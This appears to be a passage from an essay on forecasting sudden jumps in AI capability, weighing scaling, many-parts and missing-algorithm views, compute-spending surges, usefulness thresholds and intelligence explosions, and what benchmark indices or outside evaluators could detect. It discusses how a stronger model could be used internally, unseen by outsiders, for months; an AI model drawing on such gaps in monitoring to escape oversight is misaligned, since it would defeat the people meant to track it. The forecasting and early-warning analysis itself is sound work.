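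The year of smooth progress cut the many-parts view's probability by a third, because in this example its supporters thought progress might well slow down. Most of that probability went to the scaling view, which also makes a jump unlikely. The missing-algorithm view lost almost none, because its supporters also expect smooth progress until somebody makes the discovery. If they had given a smooth year a probability of only 0.1, the same observation would have cut the overall chance of a jump to 6 per cent.

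Multiplying by 0.7 for every smooth year would overstate the evidence against the missing-algorithm view, because the years are not independent tests. If language models are improving steadily for reasons unrelated to the missing algorithm, they will probably do so next year too, and another smooth year would be little evidence against that view.

A cheap system that matched the leading models on a few difficult tasks would have a much larger effect. Suppose the chance of seeing one were 0.02, 0.2 and 0.01 under the three views. Starting again from the original probabilities, the probability of the missing-algorithm view would rise to about 75 per cent and the chance of a jump to 39 per cent. This result depends on the ratios between the three numbers, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about those ratios.

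### Jumps that need no new algorithm

In the example, the chance of a jump under the scaling view is 0.05, not zero, because a jump can have other causes, such as a sudden rise in the computation a developer uses. Commenters on Sempere's post discussed a secret project costing a trillion dollars, at a time when leading projects cost about $100 million. If 10,000 times as much money bought 10,000 times as much computation, the increase would equal about six and a half years of progress at the 4.1-fold yearly growth used earlier. A ten-year jump would take more than a million times as much computation, and no developer today could find that much unused hardware.

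If a jump came from one project's sharp increase in spending, capability and computation would rise together, and capability for a given amount of computation would stay on its old trend. Chip orders and electricity use could reveal the project before its results did. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, since the Manhattan Project probably raised spending sharply above earlier levels for explosives research.

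A jump could also come from crossing a usefulness threshold, like the range that aeroplanes needed to cross the Atlantic. Step-by-step scores and the combined index would stay smooth, while revenue, usage or the number of successful cyberattacks would shoot up. People could predict such a jump if they knew where the threshold was. Grace thinks a careful observer could have forecast the effect of intercontinental missiles, because a rocket that coasts across the Atlantic has to travel at thousands of miles an hour.

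AI Impacts gives a reason to expect such jumps to be smaller than they look. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more valuable once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will then spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun will be very expensive and the buyer's net gain will be modest. Nuclear weapons fit this argument because they were a huge jump in power per kilogram, but not clearly in power per dollar. The argument is weaker when nobody knows where the threshold is, or when the gain goes to an attacker who did not pay for the research.

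An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, would make measured capability grow at an increasing rate, and faster than computation alone could explain. If the Epoch index rose by 14 points one year, 28 the next and 56 the year after, feedback would be a natural explanation. A rise of 14, then 100, then 14 would look more like the result of one discovery.

Acceleration can look like a jump when it is measured against the wrong trend. The size of British warships grew faster and faster until the 1860s. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in their size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fits the acceleration.

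AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common and rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else, so finding one is weak evidence of an explosion. However, according to the website Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the 12 months after its study of Anthropic. METR changed its mind about those bottlenecks several times during the work.

Economic data could help to identify the cause. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at benchmark results, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computation. If algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows, each chip can do more valuable work and its rental price should rise. Todd thought that prices might be rising and that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. None of these signs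 is reliable alone. For example, revenue growth across the field had sped up mainly because of Anthropic, which may only have been catching up with a rival.

### Which tests could give a warning

Independent groups can already run some of these tests. Epoch AI and university researchers can invent unfamiliar games and problems, keep them private, and replace them once developers start training on similar ones. Academic teams can remove specialised parts from small open-weight models. Only the large companies can repeat this on the largest models, where the result matters most, and they have little reason to publish it. An inexpensive way to look for an unusually efficient algorithm would be a public contest that limits computation and bans data from larger models. A small laboratory could enter, though one that had found a very valuable algorithm might prefer to keep it secret.

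The combined index can be used to detect a sudden jump in AI capabilities soon after it happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index and tests it on simulated data, where it detected a sudden acceleration within two to three months. In the paper's real data, the ten best models were within about four months' progress of each other, so a model a year ahead of its rivals would stand out. But the index covers only models that someone has tested on several benchmarks. A company could use a much stronger model internally for months before outsiders had any scores, which is why evaluators with access inside companies matter.

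Brain research will probably be too slow to inform near-term forecasts. Rewiring the cortex of young animals, waiting for them to mature and mapping their circuits takes years, and one experiment would leave room for dispute. The research could still inform long-range forecasts, especially if the kind of AI Byrnes expects is many years away.

The most convincing evidence for the missing-algorithm view would be a lasting break in the trend, or a cheap system that beats the leading models at everything, but either would appear only after the discovery. An alarm that took three months to go off would still leave time to act if the system then needed two years to become superintelligent, but it would be useless if the system needed only a few weeks. A small group working with a few computers would not show up in chip orders or electricity use, so outsiders' best chance of a warning would be an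 early result on a narrow task that used surprisingly little computation.

Even then, someone would have to recognise what the result meant. One commenter on Sempere's post objected that a trend can look continuous to a few specialists and still surprise everyone else, and asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' perspective.
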